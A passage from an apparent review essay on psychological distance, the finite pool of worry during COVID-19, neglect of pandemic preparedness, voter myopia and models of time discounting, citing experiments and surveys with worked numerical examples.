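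Sinclair and colleagues tested 17 exercises on 7,624 American adults, with more encouraging results. Exercises about the future did most to increase people's intentions to act on climate change, for example by driving less, donating or volunteering. Some of the most effective exercises asked people to imagine a future scenario involving themselves or people close to them. These exercises combine several features, including personal relevance and a vivid picture of what could happen, so their success does not show that reduced distance was responsible. The outcomes were also intentions, which participants could report without acting on them.

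Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, randomly assigned American parents to read about two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some parents read a factual report, some read AI-written letters from a stranger living in 2050, and some read letters that appeared to come from their own child. At the end, each parent decided whether to donate a real 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

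The letters made parents feel more empathy for future generations, but had no detectable effect on donations or on support for a package of climate policies. Compared with the report, letters from a parent's own child raised the share who donated by an estimated four percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10), so the study does not rule out a modest increase. The letters also seemed to make the better future look less likely, which could have weakened their appeal.

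The analysis covered only the 1,654 parents who had opened both versions of 2050. That left 659 in the group that read the report but 480 in the group with letters from a child, so parents were probably more likely to abandon the letters. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in ways that random assignment would have prevented. The parents who read the report had also spent time thinking about 2050, so the comparison shows only that letters added little to the facts. This is compatible with Sinclair and colleagues' finding that imagining the future has more effect than doing no exercise.

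### The As-If Machine

Working out what a disaster would do to one's own life is more active than reading a letter. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a program that helps people do this by writing a story. Participants first describe their circumstances. The program then writes an opening that fits those circumstances and plans how events might unfold. As participants continue the story, the program suggests short phrases, which they can accept or ignore.

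One experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 American participants. One group used the program to write for about six minutes about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other experiment, which had 894 participants, one group used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story about the same topic, and the other used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

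The table gives the differences in standard deviations. The last column shows how much of the change in attitudes a statistical model attributed to closeness.

| Topic | Comparison group | Felt closeness | Policy attitudes | Attributed to closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.33 |
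| Satellite security | Expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The program made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes far more on satellites than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had settled opinions about science funding. The news had covered it about 30 times as much as satellites over the previous two years, and political ideology predicted people's views on it better than their views on satellites. In the science experiment, the program changed the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic (by 0.32 compared with the expert-written story) but hardly affected anyone else's.

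This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also measured attitudes differently. Participants in the satellite experiment answered seven questions about importance, spending and voting. Those in the science experiment answered only two, one of which was how much American science had benefited them personally over the past decade. A story about waiting for a doctor could convince someone that the government should restore the grants without changing their answer to that question.

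The expert-written stories also differed in content from those written by the program's users. The expert story about science described a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, whereas the users wrote about a delay in care. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from what the stories were about rather than who was in them.

All measurements were taken immediately after the task, so the experiments do not show whether the effects last. Compared with unrelated writing, the program seemed to increase closeness less among older people than among younger ones. This pattern appeared in both experiments but was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

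### Why closeness may not have changed the attitudes

The figures in the last column of the table come from a mediation analysis, which is meant to divide an effect among the routes by which it might have occurred. The analysis multiplies the program's effect on closeness by the difference in attitudes associated with each unit of closeness among people in the same experimental group. In the science experiment, closeness increased by 0.80 standard deviations, and attitudes were 0.41 standard deviations more favorable for each standard deviation of closeness, which gives about 0.33.

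Random assignment supports only the first of these two numbers. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly chose who used the program, but not who felt close to the issue, so the 0.41 is a correlation with the same weakness as those in the climate surveys. They acknowledge this limit and describe their results as consistent with an effect of closeness.

Suppose a woman writing about the satellite attack realizes that she could not pay for groceries, because card payments depend on satellites. This might make the danger feel close and, separately, convince her that protecting satellites is worth the money. Closeness and support would then rise together even if closeness had no effect on support. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the participants who gave substantive answers about what had worked well mentioned discovering how much they or their daily routines relied on satellites.

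Attitudes could also affect closeness, since someone who has just decided that an issue matters may then say it feels relevant. Participants answered both sets of questions in the same session, so the timing doesn't show which came first. Some of the questions also overlapped. The satellite experiment counted feeling that the issue was relevant to one's life as closeness and its personal importance as an attitude, and answers to such similar questions would be expected to correlate.

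Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden influence would have to be to eliminate the result. It would need to produce a correlation between the unexplained parts of closeness and attitudes of about 0.40 in the science experiment and roughly 0.6 in the satellite experiment. A weak influence could not do that, but learning a surprising fact and answering overlapping questions might be strong enough together. Nobody has measured their combined effect.

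The science results give another reason for doubt. Compared with unrelated writing, the program improved attitudes by 0.10 overall, but the analysis attributed an improvement of 0.33 to closeness. If both numbers are right, something else about the program made attitudes worse by 0.23. This is possible, since some participants found a 14-month wait hard to believe. But the same numbers would appear if closeness and support were merely correlated and closeness had little effect of its own.

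A better test would give everyone the same facts about satellites and randomly vary whether the story was about the participant or a stranger. If support increased only with the personal version, closeness would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Feeling close to a risk and giving it priority

Even if closeness did improve attitudes, people might not give the risk higher priority. Participants in the satellite experiment answered on sliders from 0 to 100, so they could favor more spending on satellite security without taking money from anything else. The science experiment came closer to measuring priority because participants said what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. But the overall result combines those answers with answers about personal benefit, so it isn't a measure of priority.

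Support can also disappear when people would have to bear the cost. Keller and colleagues describe Fesenfeld and Rinscheid's surveys of more than 9,000 Germans and Americans. People who thought climate change was already a serious problem were more likely to support a general policy to limit it, but no more likely to support policies on meat and fossil-fuel cars that would be costly to them personally.

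A danger that feels close may also turn people's attention to themselves. Some participants in the science experiment said they had become absorbed in their own medical problem and thought less about how the country funds research. Similarly, a homeowner convinced that floods will reach her street might spend her savings on a flood wall. She would be giving high priority to protecting her house but doing nothing to slow climate change.

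In the UNSW article, Newell suggests that communicators should instead persuade people that they can act and that their actions will help. This is sensible, given evidence that most people already regard climate change as close, but it may not be enough either. In Sinclair and colleagues' experiment, exercises that stressed the environmental impact of people's actions reliably convinced them that those actions mattered, but did not consistently make them intend to do more.

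Priority also depends on what else people care about. Campaigns for satellite security and pandemic preparedness could each make the danger they address feel close, and voters would still have to decide how to divide the same budget between the two.

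## Pandemics and the limits of attention

People can also neglect a danger that feels close. In the spring of 2020, a woman whose house had flooded the winter before had no reason to think floods had become remote, but was probably reading about infection rates. Three years later, she might remember the lockdown vividly and give no thought to the next pandemic. Making either danger feel closer might not help much, because she still believes in both but is thinking about something else.

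Surveys taken during the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that people paid less attention to climate change than before but worried about it almost as much. Spending on pandemic preparedness rose quickly. The United States has since made deep cuts, but it is not clear that forgetting explains them.

### Limited worry or limited attention

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a finite pool of worry. On this view, their emotional capacity is limited, so when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. The finite pool of attention is the similar idea that when people notice and think about one threat more, they give less attention to others.

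Suppose a farmer thinks about drought every day and rates her worry about it at 4 out of 5. Then a pandemic arrives. If her capacity for worry is limited, her rating should fall, perhaps to 3. If the limit is only on her attention, she may think about drought once a week but still answer 4 when asked. According to a third theory, affect generalization, worry about one threat spreads to related ones, so her rating might even rise.

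Attention to a threat could fall whether people have a finite pool of worry or a finite pool of attention, so researchers have to measure worry as well as attention to tell which idea is right. The answer matters in practice because a reminder may be enough to restore a threat's priority if people have merely stopped thinking about it. Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes also assume that something is limited, but they rarely say whether it is worry or attention.

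### Climate concern before and during COVID-19

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of fairly strict lockdown. On three of four measures, people's views of how serious climate change is had not detectably changed. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", ratings had fallen by 0.10 on a five-point scale (d = 0.09). People had become very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. When asked about the UK alone, they split almost evenly.

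These results are evidence against a large loss of concern, but the questions were about beliefs rather than feelings, and Evensen and colleagues call for more research using emotional measures. The 14 months between the surveys also included large climate protests and a new British law on carbon emissions, so concern may have risen in 2019 and fallen back in 2020.

Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people's worry about COVID-19 and attention to it rose, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about it did not.

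The changes in the surveys were very small. The supplement to a preprint of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, reports 15,271 survey responses from six cities. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases, worry about climate change rose by 0.01 points and the amount people thought about it fell by 0.01. Worry about the economy rose by 0.06, which is unsurprising when lockdowns were closing businesses. The surveys are better evidence that worry about climate change did not decline than that attention to it fell much. Tweets and news coverage also shifted away from climate change as coverage of COVID-19 grew.

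In a separate American sample of 5,059 people, those who worried more about COVID-19 also worried more about climate change. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) reported in a poster on the project that when a person's worry about COVID-19 grew, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. An anxious temperament could explain the first finding but not the second, which might instead reflect periods when a person was under more stress in general.

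Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, followed 7,998 Norwegians from January 2020 to January 2021 and found that worry about climate change decreased slightly, mainly among those born before 1980. If the pandemic had used up their worry, those most afraid of infection should have shown the largest decrease. The 2,065 people who answered questions about infection showed no such pattern. However, the questions did not cover lost jobs or loneliness, and few respondents were very worried about catching the virus themselves.

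### Why priority can fall when worry does not

*COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) seems to contradict Evensen and colleagues. Beiser-McGrath compared the same British voters' answers from November 2019 and June 2020, so most of the 2019 protests came before his first survey. The share naming climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point. On a scale from 0 (put economic growth first) to 10 (put the environment first), the average answer moved about a quarter of a point towards growth.

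But Evensen and colleagues asked people to rate severity, while Beiser-McGrath measured priority by asking them to choose the single most important issue. Someone who switched from climate change to COVID-19 could still be as worried about climate change as before.

People may also have had good reasons to change their priorities. Beiser-McGrath found that the shift towards prioritising growth came from people who had a job to protect, while those who were unemployed both before and after the outbreak gave the environment higher priority. People seem to have been responding more to what they stood to lose than to emotional exhaustion.

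Survey questions that force a choice can also make concern look like a finite pool. Marasco, Romano and Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, analyzed polls from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. They found that growing concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, while growing concern about the environment often increased concern about the economy. But the polls let people name at most two important issues, and the analysis converted the answers into shares that add up to 100%. One issue's share could rise only if others fell, so the method itself produces some of the crowding out.

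Attention can affect priority more directly. In the online experiment reported in *Credible Threat*, as Gregersen and colleagues describe it, Americans tended to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on, the pandemic or climate change. Bostrom and colleagues, who ran the experiment, took this as evidence of a finite pool of worry, but limited attention would explain it just as well.

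### What tweets measure

The main evidence for the finite pool of worry during COVID-19 comes from Twitter. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) describes an analysis of nearly 19 million tweets by the political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh. Tweets mentioning climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, although Twitter had more users by then. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it contained less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh concluded that the pandemic had drawn on a finite pool of worry.

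The number of tweets about a subject measures attention, which can fall sharply while concern barely changes. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following months, while their survey showed almost no change in how serious people thought climate change was. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans shared 80% less climate content on Facebook as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires and then dropped again. Posts seem to follow events closely. Scientific American, for example, describes a study of 65 million tweets in which posts about climate change rose sharply whenever hurricanes hit.

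The fall in fear and anger is harder to dismiss than the fall in the number of tweets, because it concerns their content, but it may reflect a change in who was tweeting. For example, 100 climate tweets a day might include 60 from frightened members of the public and 40 neutral ones from scientists and news outlets. If half of the frightened people started tweeting about COVID-19 instead, the frightened share would fall from 60% to 43% (30 of 70), even though nobody had become less afraid of climate change. Smirnov and Hsieh controlled for media coverage, natural disasters and politics, but those controls would not remove this effect.

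*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extended the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets and found the same decline in expressions of fear and anxiety. The link with COVID-19 was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. The paper acknowledges that surveys favor the attention hypothesis. A more convincing test would be to follow the same accounts over time and ask their owners how worried they are.

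### Panic and neglect in pandemic budgets

Public health experts often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. According to OECD figures in the World Economic Forum's *Funding gaps threaten global health security, warns OECD* (2025), funding for pandemic preparedness grew by over 30% a year from 2019 to 2022, more than doubling in total. Investment in primary health care and sanitation fell over the same period, so spending on preparedness may have crowded out other work.

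Funding for pandemic preparedness did not last everywhere. The host of *Financing Pandemic Preparedness*, a discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS, said that preparedness had faded as a priority after COVID-19. The Independent Panel wrote in *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) that the international system was underfunded even in 2024 and that events in 2025 had upended it. Feller (2025) reported in *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* that by December 2025 the US administration was cutting billions of dollars from the health department and a quarter of the staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

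ASPR (2026), the US health department's emergency preparedness office, has since published an estimate that American health agencies would need $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029, covering biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports a request of $33.2 billion over three years for BARDA, the office that develops and buys emergency vaccines and drugs. At 2026 funding levels, BARDA would receive $5.3 billion, about a sixth of that.

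These numbers cover different budgets, so they cannot show exactly how much spending rose and fell. The gap between need and funding doesn't measure neglect either, because ASPR deliberately left competing priorities out of its estimate, and most agencies could find useful ways to spend six times their budget.

The American cuts fit the second half of the cycle, but forgetting may not be the main reason for them. The Independent Panel says the pandemic left a legacy of polarization and distrust. A government that cuts health agencies because it distrusts them has not lost interest in COVID-19 and may remember the pandemic very well.

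### Do voters reward preparedness?

Politicians might neglect preparedness because voters give them no credit for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this for natural disasters such as floods and hurricanes, using US county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, after allowing for national swings in each election.

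If the president's party raised relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person, its share of the vote there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on vote share. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Yet preparedness seemed to save much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two four-year election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within one cycle.

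Flood defenses last longer than that, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles. They assumed that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that defenses lose 6% of their value each year. Together, these assumptions reduce the savings' value by about a third per cycle. The first $7.37 is worth about $5.00 today, the next cycle's savings about $3.40, and so on, for a total of about $15.

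The standard error of the 0.105% estimate implies a 95% confidence interval for that total of roughly $3 to $27 saved per dollar, before allowing for uncertainty in the interest and depreciation rates. Even the low end exceeds the cost. But the estimate is an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra note that the next project would probably save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. The estimate also covers only damage to property and crops, so it is weak evidence of what a dollar spent on preventing pandemics would save.

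The paper's title describes voters as short-sighted, but the results give only limited support for that explanation. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem was not just that a later president got the credit. They rewarded relief payments made directly to individuals, but showed no detectable response to relief for whole communities, such as money for clearing debris. Voters may simply like receiving checks. If so, pandemic preparedness will be unpopular because its benefits are shared, regardless of when they arrive.

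*Why are Americans reluctant to invest in disaster preparedness?* (2021) reports research by the political scientist Michael Bechtel suggesting that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages over relief, not because they have never lived through a disaster. If so, living through COVID-19 would not be enough to make someone support spending to prepare for the next pandemic.

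### When it is reasonable to stop paying attention

It is sensible for people to pay somewhat less attention to a pandemic as infections fall, because they have less reason to check case numbers or avoid crowds. But the danger from one outbreak can fall without any change in the chance of another. Suppose a new pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any given year, whatever happened the year before. When one pandemic ends, the chance is still 2% a year, which gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one new pandemic over the next 20 years, so the end of an outbreak is not in itself a reason to spend less on preventing another.

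Spending could also fall after a few years without making anyone less safe, because training laboratory staff and building factories may cost more than maintaining them. Good institutions can also keep working after the public stops thinking about them. The Pandemic Fund (2026), which pays for preparedness projects in poorer countries, uses a target of detecting an outbreak within seven days, reporting it within one more and responding within another seven. In a sample of its projects, the share of outbreaks that met the target rose from 14% in the previous progress report to 52%. The sample does not represent all the fund's work, but it suggests that some countries were still improving years after the emergency.

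A decline in a country's capacity to detect outbreaks and produce vaccines is better evidence of neglect than a cut in spending. A country that spends less but can still do both as quickly as before may have finished the expensive part of its preparations. Neglect is more likely if capacity declines while scientists' estimates of the hazard stay the same, unless the country has found a better use for the money.

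Researchers could also ask the same people to estimate the chance of a new pandemic by a fixed date, once during heavy news coverage and again after it has faded. If the estimates fell although nobody had learned anything new about the hazard, the change would be a distortion. If the estimates held steady but people gave pandemics lower priority, they might have forgotten the danger or decided that other things mattered more.

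A reminder could distinguish voters who deliberately gave pandemics a lower priority from those who simply forgot about them. Researchers could randomly choose some voters to read facts they already knew about the costs of COVID-19, then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget. The reminder should not change the choices of voters who had deliberately lowered the priority. Those who had forgotten should allocate more to prevention and stand by that decision later. The researchers would need to repeat the question after a few weeks, because a reminder can also make people give a danger more weight than they would on reflection.

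## Discounting the future: exponential, hyperbolic and uncertain rates

A voter who remembers COVID-19 well and expects another pandemic may still give prevention low priority because the next one will probably come later. Economists describe this discounting with formulas that turn a delay into a weight between 0 and 1. Hyperbolic discounting gives the far future more weight than the standard exponential formula does, so it usually doesn't explain neglect of the far future, though people worried about that neglect often blame it. It is better at explaining why people put off prevention they have already decided is worthwhile.

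### Two ways to weigh a delay

In exponential discounting, a harm D years away has a weight of exp(−rD), where r is the annual discount rate. If r is 0.04, each extra year of delay lowers the weight by about 4%, whether it is the first year or the two-hundredth. The economist Paul Samuelson built this formula into a general model of choice over time in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reports that Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. Economists adopted the model anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

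In hyperbolic discounting, an outcome D years away has a weight of 1/(1 + kD), where k is the initial annual discount rate. The rate at delay D is k/(1 + kD), so it declines as the delay grows. If k is 0.05, the rate falls from 5% a year to 1.4% after 50 years and below 0.5% after 200.

| Delay | Exponential weight (r = 0.04) | Hyperbolic weight (k = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.67 | 0.67 |
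| 50 years | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 200 years | 0.0003 | 0.09 |

The exponential and hyperbolic formulas give about the same weight to a harm ten years away. But 10,000 deaths 200 years from now count as about three deaths today under the exponential formula and about 900 under the hyperbolic one.

Someone who discounts hyperbolically can still neglect a harm 30 years away if k is large. At k = 0.25, the harm has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.30 under exponential discounting at 4%. This neglect comes from discounting the next few decades steeply. Beyond about 75 years, the hyperbolic discounter gives harms more weight than the exponential discounter does.

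Under the exponential formula at 4% a year, a disaster 400 years away matters less than 2% as much as the same disaster 300 years away. Weitzman remarked in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that almost nobody feels this way about the distant future. With the hyperbolic weights in the table, the later disaster matters about 76% as much as the earlier one, which is closer to most people's intuitions.

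### Why people put off prevention

Suppose a town council is considering a sea wall that would cost 50 million dollars in 2050 and avert 100 million dollars of flood damage in 2060. The council discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.25.

In 2030, the cost is 20 years away and the damage is 30 years away. The cost counts for 50/(1 + 0.25 × 20), or 8.3 million, and the damage for 100/(1 + 0.25 × 30), or 11.8 million, so the council votes for the wall. By 2050, the cost is due immediately and counts for the full 50 million, while the damage is ten years away and counts for 100/(1 + 0.25 × 10), or 28.6 million. The council cancels the wall, although neither the cost nor the forecast damage has changed.

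The council changes its mind in 2044, six years before payment is due, when the wall's discounted cost and benefit are both 20 million. If it signed a binding contract before then, the town would get its wall. Otherwise, the council might keep approving walls planned for 20 years later and never build one.

A council that discounts exponentially would make the same choice in 2030 and 2050. The damage always comes ten years after the cost, so the ratio of the damage's weight to the cost's is always exp(−10r), where r is the discount rate. The council would favor the wall both times if its rate were below about 6.9%, and oppose it both times if its rate were higher.

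Experimenters have found similar reversals with money. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but also prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. Frederick and colleagues point out that these experiments usually ask both questions on the same day. To conclude that people will change their minds as the date approaches, researchers have to assume that people will weigh delays the same way a month later.

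A reversal of this kind is more plausibly a mistake than a high discount rate is, because it conflicts with the person's own earlier plan. But it is a mistake by their own standards only if they still endorse that plan. Frederick and colleagues note that people generally do not regard their departures from Samuelson's model as errors. For example, a council member who voted for the wall in 2030 might say in 2050 that the earlier council was too willing to spend other people's money.

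### The evidence for hyperbolic discounting

In a 1981 study by Richard Thaler, people said how much money they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These correspond to annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, the kind of decline a hyperbolic formula implies.

Most of the decline in discount rates may occur at short delays. When Frederick and colleagues plotted rates from many studies against the delays used, rates were lower at longer delays. When they left out studies with average delays of a year or less, the relationship disappeared. So there is little reason to expect a hyperbolic curve that fits choices over weeks to remain accurate over a century.

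The decline may also come from how people divide up time. Daniel Read asked people about a 24-month delay and separately about the three eight-month periods within it. The discount rates for the three periods were about the same, so people were not more patient about later periods. But the three periods together produced more discounting than the single 24-month delay. Perhaps people pay too little attention to the length of a delay, which would lead them to discount less over a long delay than over its parts combined.

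*Discounting Behavior* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2011) argues that researchers who use money to measure discount rates must also allow for the fact that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. If a man wants at least $100 in a year to give up $50 now, his discount rate seems to be 100%. But if $100 is only 1.4 times as useful to him as $50, he is asking for only 40% more benefit in return for waiting.

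Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested how widely people discount by asking 13,629 people in 61 countries about hypothetical sums of money. Americans, for example, chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and the later amount was then raised or lowered depending on their answer. People in every country discounted to some extent, and discounting varied more between individuals within a country than between countries.

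Ruggeri and colleagues found that 54% of participants showed at least one of the inconsistencies they tested for. But only about 15%, according to the study's supplement, displayed present bias, the pattern that hyperbolic discounting predicts. These people were impatient when choosing between now and a year from now, but more patient when both dates were a year later. Each participant answered only one question about the later dates, so the test could have missed small changes in patience. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that hyperbolic discounting describes nearly everyone.

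The most common inconsistency was discounting gains more than losses, which about 40% of participants did. On a scale from 0 (most patient) to 5 (least patient), participants averaged 3.6 for money they would receive and 1.5 for money they would have to pay. A catastrophe is a loss, so discount rates estimated from gains may understate how much people care about later harms.

Discounting was also greater in countries with high inflation, which is reasonable because $550 next year may buy less than $500 today. But the longest delay in the study was two years, and choices about money over that period are weak evidence of how people weigh deaths in 2100.

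### Lives saved now and lives saved later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked about deaths directly in telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households, reported in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*. In a typical question, the government could afford only one of two equally expensive pollution programs. The first would save 100 lives now, and the second would save 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question made the rejected program more attractive, so the researchers could estimate how many later lives people regarded as equal to one life today. The table gives the median answers.

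| Delay | Later lives equal to one life today | Annual rate, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

If these answers applied to catastrophes, a disaster that killed a million people 100 years from now would count as much as about 23,000 deaths today. The discount rates decline with delay, as a hyperbolic formula implies. Extending the delay from 50 to 100 years raises the number of lives only fourfold, which corresponds to a rate of less than 3% a year over those extra 50 years, although different people answered the questions about the two delays.

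Respondents varied widely around the medians. When the choice was between saving 100 lives today and 7,000 lives in 100 years, 47% still chose the 100. About 10% preferred the later program even when it saved fewer lives. These extreme answers suggest that many people were applying a rule, such as dealing with today's problems first, rather than weighing lives at a particular exchange rate.

Many people also seem to have doubted that the later program would be needed or would work. In the Washington area, where the delays were 25 to 100 years, Cropper and colleagues asked people who had always chosen the earlier program why they did so. About 31% said that technology would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. The researchers had wanted people to take the numbers of lives as given, and they acknowledge that those who mentioned technology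 may have been answering a different question. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which is closer to caring less about deaths simply because they happen later.

Self-interest doesn't seem to explain much of the discounting. In the national survey, 40% said they had thought about how the programs would affect them or their families, but these people were not significantly more likely to choose the earlier program.

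Other questions produce very different answers. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2003 study in which Shane Frederick asked American voters and students to choose between two programs that would each save 300 lives. The first would save all 300 in the respondent's own generation. The second would save 100 in that generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. Eighty percent chose the second.

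This is hard to reconcile with the answers to the pollution questions. If generations are 25 years apart, a person with the median weights above would value the second program as much as saving 100 + 100/6 + 100/11, or about 126, lives today. They should have strongly preferred the program that saved 300 lives today. Anyone who gave later lives even slightly less weight should have chosen it too, unless something else mattered to them.

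Fairness probably explains the equal split. Someone dividing 300 rescues among three present-day towns might also choose 100 each, without any view about time. The question also referred to "your children's generation", which brings to mind particular people, while the pollution questions were about anonymous lives in a given year. So the 80% does not prove that people weigh all future lives equally, but it does show that the ratio of 44 to 1 is not a fixed fact about how much Americans value the future. Frederick also tried several other formats, and many of them revealed no preference for the present generation.

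Graham and colleagues asked a representative sample of nearly 10,000 British adults to choose among three policies that distributed benefits differently across the same three generations. One set of policies would save lives and another would prevent severe floods. In both cases, only a minority chose the policy that did most for their own generation. These choices are weaker evidence of how people view very distant catastrophes, because many people's grandchildren are already alive, and a person could care a great deal about them but very little about strangers in 2300.

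### When a falling discount rate makes sense

Uncertainty can make it reasonable to discount at a falling rate. If a future benefit has a 5% hazard of being lost each year, its chance of surviving for D years is exp(−0.05D), and someone who cares only about the expected benefit will discount it exponentially at 5%.

Usually, though, nobody knows the hazard exactly. The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that a person in this position should average the chances of survival over all the hazards they think possible. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, such an average resembles a hyperbolic curve, and for one pattern of beliefs it matches the curve exactly. In that pattern, low hazards are the most likely, higher ones become steadily less likely, and the average is k. If λ stands for the hazard, the calculation is:

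∫₀^∞ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) × exp(−λD) dλ = 1/(1 + kD)

The first part is the person's belief about each hazard, and the second is the chance of surviving D years at that hazard. The average chance of survival falls more and more slowly because a benefit that has lasted a long time was probably never in much danger. With k = 0.05, the expected hazard is 5% a year at the start but only 1.4% a year for a benefit that has already survived 50 years.

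A council with these beliefs would not cancel the sea wall. Suppose it discounts only because it does not know how long people will live in the town. In 2030, its average estimate of the yearly chance that they will abandon the town is 25%, so it makes the same calculation as before and votes for the wall. If the town is still inhabited in 2050, the council has learned that the hazard is probably much lower. Its average estimate falls to about 4%, and the damage ten years ahead counts for about 71 million dollars instead of 28.6 million. That is more than the wall's cost of 50 million, so the council builds it.

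The council that cancels the wall has returned to an average hazard of 25% and ignored 20 years of evidence. A single survey in 2030 cannot distinguish the two councils because they give identical answers then. Researchers would have to ask them again as the date approached.

Sozou's explanation would also mean that hyperbolic discounters need not be impatient at all. He makes this point in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, where his hypothesis assumes that people value a later reward at its expected value and don't mind waiting. That can hardly be the whole explanation for choices like those in Thaler's study, because a person who demanded $20 in a month in place of $15 now for this reason alone would have to expect a very high chance of never being paid.

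Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about interest rates. Governments often discount the future costs and benefits of public projects at the rate they could earn on other investments, but nobody knows what that rate will be in a century. Suppose it will be either 1% or 7% permanently, with equal chances. Weitzman showed that one should average the weights that the two rates imply for future costs and benefits, instead of using the average rate, 4%.

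| Delay | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average of the two | Weight at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 50 years | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 200 years | 0.14 | 0.0000008 | 0.07 | 0.0003 |

After 200 years, the average weight is about 200 times the weight at 4%. By then the 7% case contributes almost nothing, so the average is almost exactly half the weight at 1%. The average weight therefore falls by 4% a year at the start, by 1.3% a year after 50 years, and eventually at the lowest rate anyone thinks possible.

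The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that a similar calculation seems to give the opposite result. A dollar invested for 200 years would grow to about $7 at 1% and $1.2 million at 7%. The larger amount dominates the average of the two, so the implied discount rate is nearly 7%. Gollier and Weitzman later showed that the two methods agree once the calculation allows for how much people would value extra money in each case, and that the rate still falls toward its lowest possible value.

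Weitzman's result holds only if low rates, when they occur, last a long time. If rates always returned quickly to 4%, the average weight would stay close to the last column of the table. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to estimate how much this uncertainty matters. It used two models, one in which rates drift back to a long-run average and one in which they wander with no such tendency, but the historical data could not distinguish between them. Britain and France have nevertheless adopted declining rates for assessing public projects.

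Weitzman also assumed that the project is small compared with the world economy and that its benefits do not depend on how the world turns out. A new sewer might meet these conditions, but preventing a catastrophe does not. It could do the most good in futures where growth has collapsed and interest rates are low, and its benefits would then need even more weight than the formula gives them.

### Pure time preference

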